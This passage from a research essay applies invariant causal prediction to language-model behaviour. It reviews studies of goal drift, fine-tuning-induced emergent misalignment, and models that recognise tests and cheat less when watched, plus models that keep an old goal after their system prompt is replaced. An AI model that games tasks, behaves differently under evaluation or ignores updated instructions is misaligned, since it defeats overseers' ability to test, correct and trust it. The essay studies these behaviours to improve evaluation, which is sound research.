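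Newer models resist this kind of pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found almost no drift over 30 steps in any model tested except GPT-4o mini. But when the newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several continued to drift. Only GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a second simulation, where the agents ranked emergency-room patients, most models recovered. So an agent that keeps its goal across environments with different amounts of pressure may still abandon it when the environments differ in the history the agent is given.

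Steady behaviour can also be a mistake when the instructions change. In another experiment, Menon and colleagues waited 15 steps, then replaced the system prompt with one that set the opposite goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately, but Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning kept pursuing the old one.

Some drift may be evidence of a more stable underlying preference. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security, while comments in the code supported the opposite value. When the rule favoured speed, GPT-5 mini broke it more and more often, and by the ninth of twelve tasks in all ten runs. It showed no comparable drift when the rule favoured security and the comments supported speed.

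Saebo and colleagues infer that the models have an implicit ranking of values. If so, the models departed from the goal in the prompt because they held to a preference from training. Grok Code Fast 1 was an exception, drifting away from privacy when comments argued for more useful data.

### How fully a model uses its abilities

An agent may miss its goal because it lacks the skill or because it doesn't try. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by defining goal-directedness as

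(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of abilities − random performance).

Suppose a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks. Random choices would give an average height of 15 cm, and full use of the model's abilities would give 18 cm. If its towers average 17 cm, its score is 2/3. To estimate the 18 cm, the researchers test each ability alone, such as judging a block's height from noisy measurements, then simulate how well the model would do if it used these abilities equally well in the full task.

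In a test of eight models on four block-building tasks, most did not use their abilities fully, often because they measured each block fewer times when measuring was only one part of a larger job. Encouragement in the prompt helped only somewhat. Ranking the models by score gave roughly the same order across the tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model.

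That property is how much effort a model puts into a goal someone gives it, not which goals it has. The effort may also reflect another goal. For example, Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, which would discourage repeated measurements.

*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment on models that write programs. Researchers took the internal state that encodes the next operation and copied it into a context written in another programming language, C++. The model carried out the same operation in C++ roughly nine times in ten. This is direct evidence that an internal state can guide behaviour in the same way in two settings. But the state encodes a step the model is about to take, and a goal that lasts through a whole task might not work the same way.

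### Training as the change of setting

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on code with security flaws can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations too. This is called emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when they presented nearly the same code as material for a security course, so the code's apparent purpose mattered more than the code itself.

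A model's weights are the mechanism that turns a prompt into an answer, so treating the model before and after fine-tuning as two environments means intervening on the target. With enough data, every set of prompt features should fail the invariance test. This failure would be correct but wouldn't show whether the model had acquired a new goal, lost some of its abilities or merely changed its style. Scoring the answers for misalignment doesn't fully solve this. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the results change when a different judge scores the same answers and don't separate misalignment from a general loss of capability.

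Fine-tuning may also make the model more likely to adopt a character it could already play, without necessarily creating a new goal. The persona paper identifies a few directions in the model's internal activity that were present before fine-tuning and that four unrelated subjects share. Removing these directions from the activity throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced misalignment rates of up to 45.4%.

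Researchers could instead treat each fine-tuned model as one observation, with features of the original model and the training data as predictors. Fine-tuning would then no longer count as an intervention on the target. Some of the regularities this approach needs may exist. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

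*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and stopping the training early usually prevented it. Rao, Gong and colleagues reproduced the effect in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Most of the quick recovery that models seemed to make after a little corrective training disappeared once the researchers controlled for the length of the responses. Anyone who compares training runs needs to record such features, since their effects could otherwise be mistaken for a change in the model's values.

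### Tests that the model recognises

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether 746 transcripts came from tests or from real use. It scored them by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than older ones from the same company. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, in all six models studied, probes could also separate test prompts from real ones using the model's internal activity, with an AUROC above 0.7.

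A model's ability to recognise a test matters to ICP only if it affects the model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which a model's safety-related behaviour changed when researchers strengthened or weakened its awareness of being tested. The size and direction of the change varied between models.

In a small experiment, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) used a task that tempts models to cheat by taking a shortcut. Adding a line to the prompt that described the task as part of a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison uses a single task.

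To see how this affects ICP, suppose a model cheats 7% of the time when it thinks it is being tested and 34% of the time otherwise. Suppose it thinks so in 80% of actual tests and 10% of real uses. The table shows its cheating rate in each environment. The last two rows replace the model's belief with a measurement of that belief that is right 80% of the time.

| Runs | Tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|
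| All runs | 12% | 31% |
| Model thinks it is a test | 7% | 7% |
| Model thinks it is real | 34% | 34% |
| Measurement indicates "test" | 9% | 26% |
| Measurement indicates "real" | 21% | 33% |

The first row shows that the empty set fails. Unless the researcher records recognition, the environment in effect intervenes on the target, so any set of unrelated predictors, such as the subject of the task, also fails. Once recognition is a predictor, it accounts for the whole difference and forms an invariant set, and ICP reports it as a cause of cheating. The last two rows show that measuring recognition with frequent errors is not enough, because the rates still differ between the environments.

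Recognition is hard to measure accurately because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But without being asked, Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested less often than Opus 4.5 did (2.3% compared with 11.0%).

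Asking afterwards is also a problem because the model's own behaviour may influence its answer. A model that has just cheated might conclude from the transcript that the task was a trap. Its answer would then be an effect of the behaviour being predicted rather than a cause of it. Li and colleagues found that differences between the models that wrote real-use transcripts explained 11.25% of the variation in how test-like the transcripts seemed, mostly because of writing style. Researchers who want to use recognition as a predictor should therefore measure it before the model acts.

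Perfect recognition would cause a different problem. If the model identified every test and never mistook real use for a test, recognition would be identical to the environment label. Nobody could then check whether the model behaves the same in tests and in real use when it holds the same belief about which one it is in. Recognition would pass the invariance test trivially, and any other difference between tests and real use, including a change of goal, would be attributed to it. Current models make recognition errors, which make the comparison possible.

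### What developers report

Developers' own documents show that safety is harder to assess when a model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic decided not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of extreme scenarios because the model often stated that it was being tested (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 stated such awareness much more than earlier models did, but with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

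cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a higher figure for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge connected internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice by the model. The figures for Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were 36%, 35% and 32%. cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. The score also cannot serve as a predictor in ICP, because the judge takes the model's choice into account when assigning it.

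OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target in a test with difficult or impossible tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable across settings, and that readers should consider this result alongside the findings on test awareness. Someone who saw only the tests in the table above would expect a cheating rate of 12% in real use, but the true rate was 31%.

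### When a fixed goal changes behaviour

None of these changes in behaviour shows by itself that a goal changed. A coding agent that wants to serve its employer has good reason to drop a rule when a comment warns that the rule is illegal. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) concludes that testers still lack a criterion for telling acceptable adaptation from goal drift.

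In this case, an experimenter could have a source the agent trusts tell it that the warning was mistaken. If the agent broke the rule because it was adapting to new information, it should return to following the rule. If it keeps breaking the rule, either the warning changed its priorities or it is copying the earlier violations in its record. Removing those violations from the record would help separate the two explanations.

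Larger experiments can vary several possible causes at once. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) varied 12 features of the setting independently across 11 scenarios. They collected 628,653 responses from 23 models and measured how often the models did something people would disapprove of. They set the features at random, which rules out hidden confounders.

They also had to avoid choosing environments by their outcomes. At first they saw almost none of the behaviour, so they revised the scenarios until it appeared. If they had revised only the version with a threat to the model, the threat could have looked important only because they had tuned that version. To avoid this, they judged their revisions on random combinations of features.

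A conflict between the model's goals and people's goals generally increased the behaviour. In one scenario, recent Claude models almost always sent a requested email unless there was such a conflict. When they held back, they often asked the user for clarification first. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may have a benign explanation, since a more serious disagreement is a better reason to check with the user.

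Whether the disapproved action could achieve its purpose made little difference, which counts against the idea that the models chose actions mainly for their consequences. This evidence is limited because the scenarios often indicated only subtly whether the action could work, and the researchers didn't know what the models believed about it.

The same uncertainty applies to Fable 5.2's response to the word "benchmark". The model's goal might always be a high grade, and it might predict that a benchmark will penalise shortcuts. Alternatively, the word might activate a different motive, regardless of the grading rules. OpenAI calls a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario "metagaming". It notes that it may be hard to tell whether a model does this for its own sake or as a means to something else.

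An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by varying the word and the grading rule independently. The table shows what each explanation predicts if the model believes the prompt's description of the grading.

| Prompt mentions a benchmark | Shortcuts lower the grade | Always wants a high grade | "Benchmark" activates another motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Takes shortcut | Takes shortcut |
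| No | Yes | Avoids shortcut | Takes shortcut |
| Yes | No | Takes shortcut | Avoids shortcut |
| Yes | Yes | Avoids shortcut | Avoids shortcut |

If models assume that benchmarks penalise shortcuts, adding just the word moves them from the first row to the last, where both explanations make the same predictions. Their predictions differ in the middle rows. Real models would probably fall between the two explanations, so the researcher would compare how much each change alters the rate of shortcuts.

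The researcher should write down the proposed goal and the model's assumed beliefs before seeing the results, then test the predictions in settings that were not used to choose that goal or those beliefs. Even a successful prediction would depend on the assumed planner.

Varying the prompt also can't reveal every problem, however many prompts a researcher tries. Lopez-Paz treats the contexts in which someone questions a language model as environments, but warns that contexts from a single model are not independent sources. Comparing them can show the influence of wording, but not errors shared across the model's whole training corpus or a proxy that the model pursues in every context tried.
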